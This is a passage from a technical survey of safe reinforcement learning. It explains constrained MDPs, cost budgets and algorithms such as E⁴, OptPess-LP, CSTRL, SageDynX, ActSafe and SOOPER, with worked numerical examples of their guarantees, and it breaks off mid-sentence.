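An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a definite action in each state, but with a budget, the best policy may need to randomize. Suppose the agent knows that the bridge in the river example holds with probability one half, and its chance of ever falling must not exceed 0.1. Crossing is worth 4.5 and staying is worth 2. A policy without randomness either crosses at some point, with a 50% chance of falling, or never crosses, so the best one within the budget is worth 2. But if the agent crosses with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays forever, its chance of falling is 0.1, and the policy is worth $0.2 \times 4.5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.5$.

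Ordinary dynamic programming can't find such policies, because the best action in a state depends on how much of the budget the agent spends elsewhere. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses the standard alternative, linear programming. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities. The transition rules are also linear in them, since the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. A linear program can therefore find the $q$ with the highest expected reward within the budget. At step $h$ in state $s$, the policy then takes each action $a$ with probability proportional to $q_h(s,a)$.

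Discounting the cost can let an agent meet the budget by delaying a risky action. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an agent that waits 16 steps before crossing has a discounted expected cost of $0.5 \times 0.9^{16} \approx 0.09$. This is within the budget, but the agent's chance of falling is still one half.

### E⁴: adding an escape policy

Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴), the algorithm by Bossens and Bishop, adds a discounted cost budget to the E³ algorithm. Like E³, it is designed for an agent that learns without resets. The simulation lemma applies to costs as well as rewards, and the budget of $d - 2\varepsilon$ mentioned earlier leaves room for one tolerance of model error and one of truncation error:

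$$\text{true cost} \;\le\; \text{modelled cost} + \varepsilon \;\le\; \text{modelled cost over } T \text{ steps} + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; d.$$

The lemma covers only known states. When an E³ agent reaches an unknown state, it tries the action it has tried least, which could use up any budget. E⁴ therefore adds an escape policy that leads back to the known states.

To plan the escape, the agent assumes that every step in an unknown state has the maximum cost. It also assumes the worst transition probabilities within an uncertainty set, a range of probabilities that should contain the true ones. At each step of its wandering, it adds the cost so far to the worst-case expected cost of escaping after one more step. Once the sum comes within one maximum step cost of the budget for unknown states, the agent stops wandering and escapes. (Wendl and colleagues' method, described in the next section,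 uses a similar rule to decide when to switch to a safe policy.) After the escape, the agent spends $T$ steps in the known states at low cost before exploring again.

In a worked example by Bossens and Bishop, less than half of the budget is left for exploration. The discount factor is 0.98, a step costs at most 1, the tolerance is 1 and the total budget is 25. They set aside 10 for low-cost stretches in known states and 4 for crossing unknown ones, then add back 1 to correct for the tolerance. This leaves 12 for the exploration policy, which plans with 10 after subtracting the two tolerances. By their calculation, an agent that then reaches an unknown state can take 21 steps there, 18 of them wandering. It must then stay in known states for 196 steps before its next attempt.

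### The main theorem and its conditions

Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, E⁴ finds a policy that is within the budget and at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best such policy. It needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the horizon, and the maximum reward and cost. With high probability, the expected discounted cost from the agent's current state also stays within the budget throughout learning.

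The polynomial is very large. For ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum value, Bossens and Bishop's formula for practical use requires about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ visits to a state before it counts as known. The sharper analysis of R-max requires about 160,000 tries of each state-action pair for the same tolerance, ignoring a constant. Bossens and Bishop suggest starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it later.

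The theorem also has several conditions:

- The agent starts with some known states, and from every known state it must have a cheap policy that stays among them.
- The diameter, the longest expected journey between any two states by the best route, must be short enough for the agent to escape within its budget.
- The uncertainty sets must contain the true transition probabilities but be narrow enough for an escape to exist even in the worst case.
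- The best policy within the tightened budget must be nearly as good as the best policy within the full one.

The second condition excludes traps, because a trap makes the diameter infinite. E⁴'s guarantee therefore doesn't cover a river with a pit that the agent can't leave. Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that even their own ten-by-ten grid has a larger diameter than the condition allows. They argue that the condition can be relaxed where the agent can retrace its steps, because the way back is then about as long as the way out.

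The agent needs outside knowledge to get narrow uncertainty sets for states it has never visited. In the grid example, an expert knows that each move fails at most 10% of the time and that opposite walls are at least five steps apart. The grid has 91 unknown states and five actions, so 455 such sets must all be correct.

Polynomial computing time is less certain than the theorem suggests. Bossens and Bishop propose four planners. One, a linear program, ignores uncertainty about transitions. Two use dynamic programming, and Bossens and Bishop leave a full analysis of these to later work. The fourth, a gradient method, has only been proved to find a local optimum, although they argue that a large enough neural network would find the global one. They illustrate the algorithm with worked examples but report no experiments.

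The limit also applies anew at every step to the discounted cost from then on, so earlier violations don't use up the budget. With a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.98, an agent could have a 50% chance of a violation on every step forever and still be within the budget, since $0.5/(1-0.98) = 25$.

### Violations that cancel and violations that don't

A second line of work considers agents that learn over $K$ separate episodes. It measures the regret, which is the total shortfall, and the total violation of the budget. Efroni and colleagues point out that the second total can mean two things. Let $C_k$ be the expected cost of the agent's policy in episode $k$. The totals are

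$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(C_k - d\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, C_k - d).$$

In the first, a cheap episode cancels an expensive one. In the second, it doesn't.

The difference matters because a popular family of algorithms tends to alternate between episodes that go over budget and episodes that stay under it. These algorithms give cost a weight $\lambda$ and solve an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. They raise $\lambda$ when the agent goes over budget and lower it when the agent stays under. In the river example, crossing is then worth $4.5 - 0.5\lambda$ and staying is worth 2, so the agent always crosses when $\lambda$ is below 5 and always stays when it is above 5. If $\lambda$ fluctuates around 5 so that the agent crosses in one episode out of five, the agent is 0.4 over budget in that episode and 0.1 under budget in each of the other four. After 1,000 such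 episodes, the first total is 0 and the second is 80.

Efroni and colleagues analyse both approaches for agents that start without knowing the transitions, rewards or costs. OptCMDP solves a linear program over all the models that fit the data and follows the most favourable solution. Its regret and its violation, without cancelling, are both at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For the price-based algorithms, which need much less computation, they prove similar rates only for the total that allows cancelling. They leave open whether a stronger guarantee is possible.

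OptCMDP uses optimistic estimates of both cost and reward, so it will try a policy that might be within budget even if it probably isn't. Its average violation per episode goes to zero, but its total violation over $K$ episodes may grow with $\sqrt{K}$.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent can avoid violations altogether if it knows a baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. It can use the gap between the two, called the slack, for exploration.

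Suppose the river has a ladder that resets the agent between episodes, and the agent may fall at most 0.1 times per episode on average. The baseline is to stay on the bank, which has a cost of 0 and leaves a slack of 0.1. The agent knows nothing about the bridge, so it assumes it will certainly fall, but it can still cross with probability 0.1. If it later concludes that the chance of a fall is at most 0.8, it can raise this probability to $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, and once it knows the true chance is 0.5, it can raise it to 0.2. Unlike ASE, it needs no practice bridge, because the budget allows occasional falls.

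*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. For each state-action pair, the agent adds a margin to the estimated cost and a bonus to the estimated reward. Both shrink as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that pair. The agent then uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. It follows the baseline until its data show that the baseline's pessimistic cost is comfortably within the budget.

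The pessimistic test may exclude the optimal policy at first, which would invalidate the usual argument for optimism. A mixture of the optimal policy and the baseline can still pass, because the baseline's slack offsets the test's extra margin. The mixture has a lower expected reward than the optimal policy, so the algorithm compensates with a larger reward bonus, which must increase as the slack gets smaller.

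With high probability, every policy that OptPess-LP follows is within the budget, and for large $K$ its regret is at most about

$$\frac{H^3}{\text{slack}}\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

This regret bound is $H/\text{slack}$ times the bound for OptCMDP. With ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, guaranteeing zero violation makes the bound ten times larger. An earlier algorithm that Liu and colleagues cite also had zero violation, but it required known transition probabilities, and its regret grew like $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps.

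The early phase can be very long. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, the margin added to each cost estimate is 101 times a basic error bar. In a run of a billion episodes at 95% confidence, the agent follows the baseline for about 140 million episodes before it is allowed to try anything else, even if the baseline always visits the same states.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this wait by mixing from the first episode. Before each episode, their algorithm CSTRL calculates a pessimistic cost for the policy it would like to try. If this exceeds the budget, the agent follows the baseline instead with probability

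$$\psi = \frac{\text{pessimistic cost} - \text{budget}}{\text{pessimistic cost} - \text{baseline cost}}.$$

If the pessimistic cost is 4, the budget is 2 and the baseline cost is 1, then the baseline's weight is two thirds and the expected cost is at most $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$.

CSTRL is designed for agents with several conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy use, and a given preference between them. With a single objective, its bound on the final policy's shortfall after $K$ episodes is about $(H^5/\text{slack}^2)\sqrt{S^3A/K}$, which is $H^2/\text{slack}$ times Liu and colleagues' bound on the *average* shortfall. The newer theorem therefore covers more problems, but the learning it guarantees with a single objective is slower. Li and colleagues also mention DOPE (Bura and colleagues, 2022) as another method that uses a known safe policy to achieve zero violation.

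### When no safe policy is known

Li and colleagues suggest that a baseline is often available in practice, such as a cautious rule-based driving program with strict speed limits. If its exact cost is unknown, the agent can measure it by following the baseline for a while, which keeps expected cost within the budget. With ten steps per episode, a slack of 1 and a run of a million episodes, their formula allows up to about 14,600 episodes for this at 95% confidence.

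If no baseline is known, the agent needs an estimation phase before zero violation can begin. In Li and colleagues' version, one learning algorithm looks for a low-cost policy while a second keeps shifting weight towards whichever constraint is hardest to satisfy. The phase ends when the observed costs are clearly below every budget. A random mixture of the policies tried so far then becomes the baseline, and with high probability the agent stays within its budgets from then on.

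The total violation is at most the maximum cost of an episode times the number of episodes in this phase, so it doesn't grow with the length of the run. But with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a best possible slack of 1, the phase lasts about two million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Liu and colleagues have a second algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires the expected cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. It uses the price-based approach and, in episode $k$, aims below the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its total violation is also bounded by a constant, but only if later episodes under budget can offset early ones over it. In the same example, the constant is more than six billion, again ignoring a constant factor. An agent that exceeded its budget by the maximum in every episode would take more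 than 600 million episodes to reach it. Li and colleagues' bound is stronger because episodes under budget don't offset those over it.

### Exploring before the preference is known

Designers may not know in advance how they will want to weigh speed against energy use. Li and colleagues' second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores once and can then compute a policy for any preference without further trials. During exploration, it replaces the reward with a measure of the agent's uncertainty about each state-action pair, so the agent seeks out the pairs it knows least about. As before, the baseline and the pessimistic costs keep the agent within the budget.

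This flexibility makes the bound about $H\sqrt{S}$ times larger. With ten states and ten steps, the agent needs about a thousand times as many episodes for the same accuracy. It still observes all the rewards as it explores, so the theorem covers new preferences between known objectives but not new objectives whose rewards the agent never observed.

### Limits on every step

A budget for the whole episode lets the agent offset a dangerous step with several harmless ones. Step-wise constraints can prevent this, but the term refers to two different conditions. Li and colleagues use one that limits the expected cost at a given step, averaged over everything that might have happened by then, so the agent can still offset a high cost in one state with a low cost in another.

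*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi et al., 2026) uses a stricter condition. Every action the agent takes must have a mean cost below a threshold $\tau$ and lead only to states that also have a safe action. As with ASE, this defines a set of safe actions that the agent can keep taking until the episode ends.

Their algorithm, Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE), approaches this set from the opposite direction. ASE starts with a small set of actions and adds those it has proved safe, while SVAE starts with all actions and removes those it has found to be unsafe. It needs no known safe policy, only that one exists, but it commits violations along the way. Without cancelling, these add up to at most about

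$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2.$$

If every action above the threshold exceeds it by at least $\Delta$, the first term becomes $SAH/\Delta$ and the total grows only with powers of $\log K$.

Some actions are much harder to rule out than others. Zuo and colleagues give an action whose mean cost exceeds the threshold by $g$ a difficulty of $1/g^2$, which is 100 for $g = 0.1$. A state with two such actions has a difficulty of 200. An action that is harmless in itself but leads to this state once in a thousand tries has a difficulty of 200,000, because the agent must reach the state to learn about it.

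Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the sum of these difficulties over all the states that safe policies can reach, and let $\sigma^2$ be the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy. The regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{SAHK\sigma^2} + S\sqrt{AH^3\min(K,\mathcal{C})} + S^2AH^2.$$

The constraint can even make the reward easier to learn. If it excludes all the actions with random outcomes and the rewards aren't random either, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the first term vanishes. The second remains. Zuo and colleagues prove that, for suitable problem sizes, any algorithm has an expected regret of at least about

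$$\sqrt{SAHK\sigma^2} + \sqrt{SAH\min(K,\mathcal{C})}$$

on some problem. The first terms match, and the second terms differ by a factor of $H\sqrt{S}$, so there may still be room for a better algorithm or a stronger lower bound.

The next table gives the number of episodes after which each regret bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.1 out of a possible 10. The figures are for ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, and they leave out constants and logarithms.

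| Algorithm | Episodes | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best without constraints | 2 million | No limit |
| SVAE, worst case | 20 million | Grow like $\sqrt{K}$, per step |
| OptCMDP | 2 billion | Grow like $\sqrt{K}$, per episode |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | 200 billion | Bounded, with cancelling |
| OptPess-LP | 200 billion | None |

SVAE's figure isn't directly comparable with those below it, because it measures shortfall against the best policy that is safe at every step. If $\mathcal{C}$ is finite, the term that dominates SVAE's bound in very long runs is no worse than the best rate without constraints. All these figures come from worst-case proofs, so an actual agent may learn much faster.

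### Doing no worse than a baseline

Conservative exploration constrains the reward itself by requiring the agent to earn at least a fixed share of what a baseline policy would have earned by the same time. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a special case of a constrained decision process. They credit Garcelon and colleagues (2020) with extending conservative exploration from simple repeated choices to reinforcement learning.

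The agent first follows the baseline policy to build up a reserve of reward, then uses that reserve to explore. Suppose it must collect at least 95% of the reward the baseline would have collected, and an exploratory episode might yield none. It can then run one exploratory episode after every 19 baseline episodes. As it finds better policies, it collects more reward and can explore more.

This suits a company that wants to improve a working system without losing revenue. It is only as safe as the baseline, and only if harm shows up as lost reward. Efroni and colleagues say that these algorithms are too conservative to perform well in practice. They also say that Garcelon and colleagues' guarantee requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover traps either.

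### Rare disasters within the budget

The most serious objection to budgets, raised in the first section, is that an acceptable average can hide a small chance of disaster. The first episode of CSTRL is an example. Suppose an episode has ten steps that cost at most 1 each, the budget is 2 and the baseline costs 1. The agent follows the baseline with probability 8/9 and otherwise acts at random. Even if every random step costs 1, the expected cost is $\tfrac19 \times 10 + \tfrac89 \times 1 = 2$, so this counts as zero violation, although one agent in nine starts by acting at random in an environment it knows nothing about.

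Bossens and Bishop reply that exceeding the budget on a single run is dangerous but usually not catastrophic. This is reasonable if the cost stands for energy, money or wear. For users who want a limit on individual runs, they suggest lowering the budget by three standard deviations of the cost. If costs follow a normal distribution, a run then exceeds the original budget about 0.1% of the time. If nothing is known about the distribution, the method guarantees only that this happens at most 10% of the time. In their worked example, the budget is 25 and the total discounted cost lies between 0 and 50, so its standard deviation could be as high as 25. Three standard deviations would then be 75, which is more than the whole budget, so the method works only if there is evidence that the cost varies much less.

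Another reply is to count only disasters as costs and set the budget to 0.01. As explained earlier, this guarantees a risk of disaster of at most 1% per episode, but it also limits the slack to at most 0.01. With a slack of 0.01 instead of 1, the leading term of OptPess-LP's regret bound is a hundred times larger, and the initial phase with the baseline is about ten thousand times longer. In the earlier example, the agent would follow the baseline for more than a trillion episodes before trying anything new.

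## Plan against every plausible model and keep a fallback

The algorithms in the previous section learn a separate set of probabilities for every state-action pair. A robot can't do this, because its position and speed vary continuously, so it is almost never in exactly the same state twice. It has to assume that an action has similar effects in similar states.

Robotics researchers start from the set of all dynamics models that fit the data so far. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model in this set. Within that limit, it plans optimistically, as if the most favourable model were true, and it always keeps a safe fallback available.

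### Calibrated models

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, describe the robot by

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + \text{noise},$$

where the function $f$ is unknown and the noise never exceeds a known limit $\bar\eta$. If the state consists of four numbers, the agent fits four Gaussian processes. Each one gives an estimate $\mu_i(s,a)$ of the next value of one number, with a standard deviation $\sigma_i(s,a)$. A model counts as plausible if it stays within $b$ standard deviations of the estimate everywhere:

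$$|f_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s,a)| \le b\,\sigma_i(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } i.$$

The learned model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics satisfy this condition after every update, so $\delta$ bounds the probability that the condition ever fails. The agent never reconsiders a model that an update has ruled out. The set of plausible models can therefore only shrink, and a plan that was safe under all of them stays safe.

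For a state of $n$ numbers, Prajapat and colleagues use

$$b = B + \sqrt{2I + 2\ln(n/\delta)}.$$

Here $I$ is the information that the data provide about the function, and $B$ limits how irregular the function can be. With $B = 2$, $I = 10$, four numbers and 95% confidence, $b$ is about 7.4, which is far more usable than the 480 standard deviations that SafeMDP's older formula required. But the designer must still supply $B$, and if $B$ is too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the set from the start.

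### How one-step errors grow

Narrow error bars for one step can still allow large errors over many steps. How fast the errors grow depends on a Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if any two inputs a distance $x$ apart give outputs at most $Lx$ apart.

Let $L$ be this constant for the robot under a fixed policy, and let $w$ be the largest difference between two plausible models over one step. If the predicted and true positions are $d_h$ apart after $h$ steps, then

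$$d_{h+1} \le L\,d_h + w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_h \le w\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

For a one-step error of 1 mm, this gives the following limits on the total error:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 20 | 8.8 mm | 20 mm | 57 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.16 m |

If $L$ is below 1, the robot's controller corrects deviations and the total error never exceeds $w/(1-L)$, which is 10 mm for $L = 0.9$. If $L$ is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the horizon, and Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees then depend exponentially on the horizon too. They note that earlier work on learning without constraints avoided this with different assumptions. For a standard class of linear control problems, those assumptions amount to knowing a policy that keeps the system stable. With such a policy, the analysis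 by Prajapat and colleagues gives growth similar to that in the earlier work.

### SageDynX: optimistic and pessimistic plans

Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SageDynX, is for an agent that learns in a single run without resets. The agent knows which places are safe but not where its actions lead, the reverse of SafeMDP's agent. For example, a drone may know where the obstacles are but not how it will respond to its controls in wind.

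The agent starts in a safe set, such as a region where it can hover indefinitely. It then considers two sets of policies, each planned $H$ steps ahead:

- A policy is in the pessimistic set if, under *every* plausible model and any possible noise, it avoids all obstacles and ends in the safe set.
- A policy is in the optimistic set if it does so under *at least one* plausible model, while keeping a margin $\varepsilon$ from every limit.

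Suppose the drone has to fly through a gate with 30 cm of clearance on each side. If it can predict its position at the gate only to within 50 cm, the flight may be in the optimistic set but is not in the pessimistic set. Once it can predict its position to within 20 cm, the flight can enter the pessimistic set too. If the model is calibrated, the set of truly safe policies contains the pessimistic set and is contained in the optimistic set.

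The agent executes only pessimistic policies, so it always has a plan that ends in the safe set. After a few steps it can make a new plan from wherever it is, and if it finds nothing better, it can follow the rest of the old one back to the safe set and stay there. This fallback remains valid after every update because the set of plausible models only shrinks.

### Why a missed target is still informative

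To learn, the agent must collect data where its model is uncertain. SafeMDP's agent can go directly to such a place, but a drone with unknown dynamics can't be sure of reaching its target. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the drone learns something even if it misses.

Suppose the drone plans with one of the plausible models and expects to reach a point where its uncertainty is at least $\varepsilon_d$. If it stays near the planned path, it passes close to that point, and the uncertainty there must also be fairly high because it changes only gradually from place to place. If the drone strays far from the path, the model must have been noticeably wrong at some step, which is possible only where the error bars were wide. In both cases, the drone makes at least one measurement where its uncertainty is at least $\varepsilon_c$, provided that

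$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w(\varepsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k.$$

Here $L_w$ is the Lipschitz constant of the uncertainty. With $L = 1$, $L_w = 0.1$ and no noise, $\varepsilon_d$ is 6.7 times $\varepsilon_c$ for a 20-step plan and 117 times $\varepsilon_c$ for a 50-step plan. To reduce its uncertainty to 1 cm, an agent that plans 20 steps ahead must therefore treat measurements as informative until the uncertainty falls to 1.5 mm.

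Exploration must end after finitely many rounds because each round provides a minimum amount of information about $f$, and the total amount available grows slowly. The number of rounds is at most the largest $n$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{b_n^2\,\gamma_n} \le \frac{C}{\varepsilon_c^2},$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ rounds can provide and $C$ depends on the horizon and the noise. Halving $\varepsilon_c$ thus increases the limit at least fourfold.

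Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm. With the smoothest common kernel, it differs from the upper bound only in the power of a logarithm. For a state of $n$ numbers, that power is $2n$ in the upper bound and $n/2$ in the lower bound. If the state has four numbers and the tolerance is 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the bounds differ by a factor of about 9,500, ignoring constants.

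### What noise does to the margin

The guarantee compares the agent only with policies that keep the margin $\varepsilon$ from every obstacle. Prajapat and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the user likes, "subject to noise", which is an important qualification.

The proof for full exploration requires a margin of at least four times the total error that can build up along a plan. With $L = 1$, $L_w = 0.1$, a 20-step plan and at most 1 mm of noise per step, the required margin is about 1.5 m, however much data the agent collects. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that SageDynX will find flights through a gate with 30 cm of clearance, although it may still find them, since the agent can execute any policy it has certified. The theorem about rewards requires an even larger margin.

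The guarantee also excludes policies that the agent can't reach by gradual changes. For example, a car might be able to stop safely in front of a ditch or clear it at full speed, but fall in at any speed in between. An agent that starts with stopping and gradually expands the set of policies it has certified as safe will never certify the jump.

### When the agent stops exploring

SageDynX explores only until it can prove that its current policy is good enough. Exploring everything the agent can reach safely before looking for a good policy would waste a lot of time.

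For this it computes two values. The optimistic value $J^o$ is the highest expected reward over $H$ steps under any plausible model and any policy in the optimistic set. If the model is calibrated, no policy covered by the guarantee can earn more than this. The pessimistic value $J^p$ is the highest reward that the agent can be sure of. For each certified policy, it takes the reward under the average model and subtracts the most that model errors could cost. The agent stops exploring when

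$$J^p \ge J^o - K\varepsilon.$$

The best achievable reward is at most $J^o$, so the agent's policy falls short of it by at most about $K\varepsilon$. The agent can stop even if its model is still poor in places that don't affect the result.

Before using the final policy, the agent has to reach the right starting point inside the safe set, and it may miss slightly. The constant $K$ therefore includes an allowance for the error in getting there. Suppose the agent plans 15 steps ahead, needs up to five steps to reach its starting point, and has reduced its uncertainty to 1 cm. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and moving the robot by a metre changes it by at most 1. With the same Lipschitz constants as before and no noise, Prajapat and colleagues' formula puts the gap at about 3.3 out of a possible 15. However, their proof that the agent eventually stops only guarantees that the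 two values come within a slightly larger distance of each other than the formula allows. If the agent uses that distance as its threshold, the gap is about 5.1.

For the allowance for the journey to hold, the agent must already know the dynamics inside the safe set to within $\varepsilon_c$ for every possible action. In this example, a drone that hovers in its safe region would have to know the effect of every control input there, including full thrust, to within 1.5 mm, which is almost seven times as accurate as what it has to learn elsewhere. The agent must also be able to steer between any two points of the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

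The safety guarantee holds for as long as the agent runs, but the reward guarantee covers only the next $H$ steps. Prajapat and colleagues call this a limitation and leave longer horizons to future work.

### SageDynX in simulation

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone that had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated car that had to stay on a track. They compared SageDynX with an agent that never updates its model and a two-stage agent that explores for a fixed time before starting the task. They measured regret as the total distance, summed over time, between each agent's position and that of an agent that knows the true dynamics.

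SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of the others in both tasks, averaged over ten runs. Its regret rose at first while it collected data, but then the agent stayed close to the ideal path. Part of its advantage over the two-stage agent comes from the test design, which required that agent to explore for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, whether or not it needed to. SageDynX also had lower regret than the agent without learning in a third test, which used a pendulum and started from only 27 data points. Planning one sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, which is fast enough for real-time use.

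The program differs from the theorem in two ways. The agent plans a fixed sequence of actions instead of a policy that reacts to what happens. More importantly, it can't check infinitely many plausible models, so it draws a finite number at random and makes sure its plan is safe under each. In theory, the agent then needs a safety margin that depends on the number of samples. Prajapat and colleagues left out this margin and instead chose a number of samples that worked well in their tests.

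The number of samples matters because the agent may not draw a dangerous model. If a plan would fail under 5% of the models the agent could draw, 20 random samples will all miss the problem about 36% of the time, and 100 samples about 0.6% of the time. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes this shortcut in its theory, using finitely many sampled models in place of the worst case over the whole set. Its guarantee about reward covers only the final policy, as discussed in the first section.

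### ActSafe: explore first, earn later

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the same kind of guarantee for an agent whose expected cost must stay within a budget. The agent learns in episodes and starts with some policies it knows are within the budget.

In the first stage, ActSafe ignores the reward. In each episode, the agent chooses the certified policy that it expects to lead through the most uncertain states, and it uses the new data to certify more policies. After a fixed number of episodes, the second stage begins and the agent maximises the reward. According to As and colleagues, an agent that pursued reward from the beginning could get stuck, because the best policy may lie outside the set it has certified so far and nothing would lead it to expand the set in the right direction.

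To certify a new policy, the agent compares it with one it has already certified. It takes the worst-case cost of the old policy over all plausible models and adds a limit on how much the change could cost. If the two policies' actions differ by $x$ at every step, this limit is

$$T\Big[\min(L_c\,x,\,2C) + T\,C\min\Big(\frac{L_f\,x}{\sigma},\,1\Big)\Big]$$

for episodes of $T$ steps. $C$ is the highest cost of a step, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics.

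This makes each policy update very small. With 100 steps per episode, a maximum cost of 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise of 0.1, changing every action by 0.001 adds about 100 to the cost estimate, which is as much as any policy could incur in an episode. If the old policy leaves 5 of the budget unused, the new policy's actions may differ from the old policy's by at most 0.00005.

The limit also becomes stricter as the noise decreases, because the proof, like the simulation lemma, measures how much the distributions of next states overlap. Without noise, the distributions don't overlap at all, even if the two outcomes differ only slightly.

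As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget and the final policy is near-optimal after a finite number of episodes. The agent may earn almost no reward until the second stage begins. They report efficient and safe exploration with a Gaussian process model. They also tested a neural network version on standard tasks, some of which the agent had to solve from images. This version had significantly fewer constraint violations than other methods, which is weaker than the proven guarantee.

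### SOOPER: switch before the budget runs out

Wendl and colleagues want the agent to earn reward while it is still learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a cautious fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or old records.

At each step, the agent adds up the cost so far, the cost of the action it would like to take, and a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would cost from then on. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy for that step. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already spent 15. If the action and the fallback policy after it would cost at most 8, the total is 23, so the agent takes the action. If they could cost 11, the total is 26, so it uses the fallback policy instead.

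SOOPER uses the fallback policy more sparingly than CSTRL, where a random draw before each episode determines whether the agent follows the baseline. A SOOPER agent can start every episode with its own policy and switch to the fallback only if it comes close to the limit.

The fallback policy has to be good at recovering from trouble, because the proof assumes that its expected cost from *every* state is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. A driving policy that brakes to a halt may be safe in a car park, but it doesn't meet this condition on a motorway, and the learning agent may have driven the car there before the fallback takes over.

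### The price of uncertainty

The agent can't compute the fallback policy's highest cost over all plausible models, so it uses the average model and adds a penalty at each step. The penalty is the model's uncertainty multiplied by

$$\lambda = \bar C\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,b}{\sigma},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $\bar C$ is essentially the highest cost of a step, and $\sigma$ is again the noise. With four variables, $\gamma = 0.99$, $b = 3$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar C = 1$, $\lambda$ is about 8,900. Even an uncertainty of 0.001 then adds 8.9 per step, although no real step can cost more than 1. An agent with this penalty would use the fallback policy almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate.

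Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a tunable setting in their tests. On one task, increasing it kept the agent reliably within its budget, and the agent earned only slightly less reward than with smaller values.

### A gap in the safety proof

Wendl and colleagues prove safety by induction. The fallback policy is within the budget at the start. Each permitted action leaves enough of the budget for the fallback policy, so the agent can always switch to it in time.

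This argument works only if actions have no random outcomes. Suppose the agent has to cross two bridges in a row, each of which fails half the time, and its budget is 0.6 expected falls per episode. The fallback policy is to stay where it is, which never causes a fall. For simplicity, assume there is no discounting and the agent knows these probabilities exactly.

At the first bridge, the cost so far is 0 and the expected cost of crossing is 0.5, so the rule lets the agent cross. If the bridge holds, the cost so far is still 0, so the rule lets the agent cross the second bridge too. The agent's chance of falling on one of the two bridges is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which exceeds the budget.

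The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that the future cost an agent faces after a step can't exceed what the agent *expected* before it. When outcomes are random, some agents go over the budget through bad luck, while the lucky ones can use the same budget again. To stay within 0.6 on average, the agent would have to count 0.5 against its budget for the first crossing even if the bridge held. The gap matters less for a robot whose movements are nearly deterministic.

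### Learning to do without the fallback

Between episodes, the SOOPER agent practises in its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the agent would have to switch to the fallback policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there.

Suppose one route earns 3 before the switch and the fallback policy would earn at least 4 after it, for a guaranteed total of 7. The agent learns to take another route if it earns 9 without a switch, but not if it earns only 6. The budget doesn't appear anywhere else in this planning problem, so the agent can solve it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

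The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states in the simulation, so it explores while it pursues the reward. One part of the bonus rewards the agent for investigating states that could turn out to be valuable. The other part helps it reduce the uncertainty that makes it switch too early, so it replaces ActSafe's first stage. This second part declines more slowly during an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it keeps 61% of its initial weight after 100 steps, compared with 37% for the first part.

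Wendl and colleagues prove that the total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of the order of

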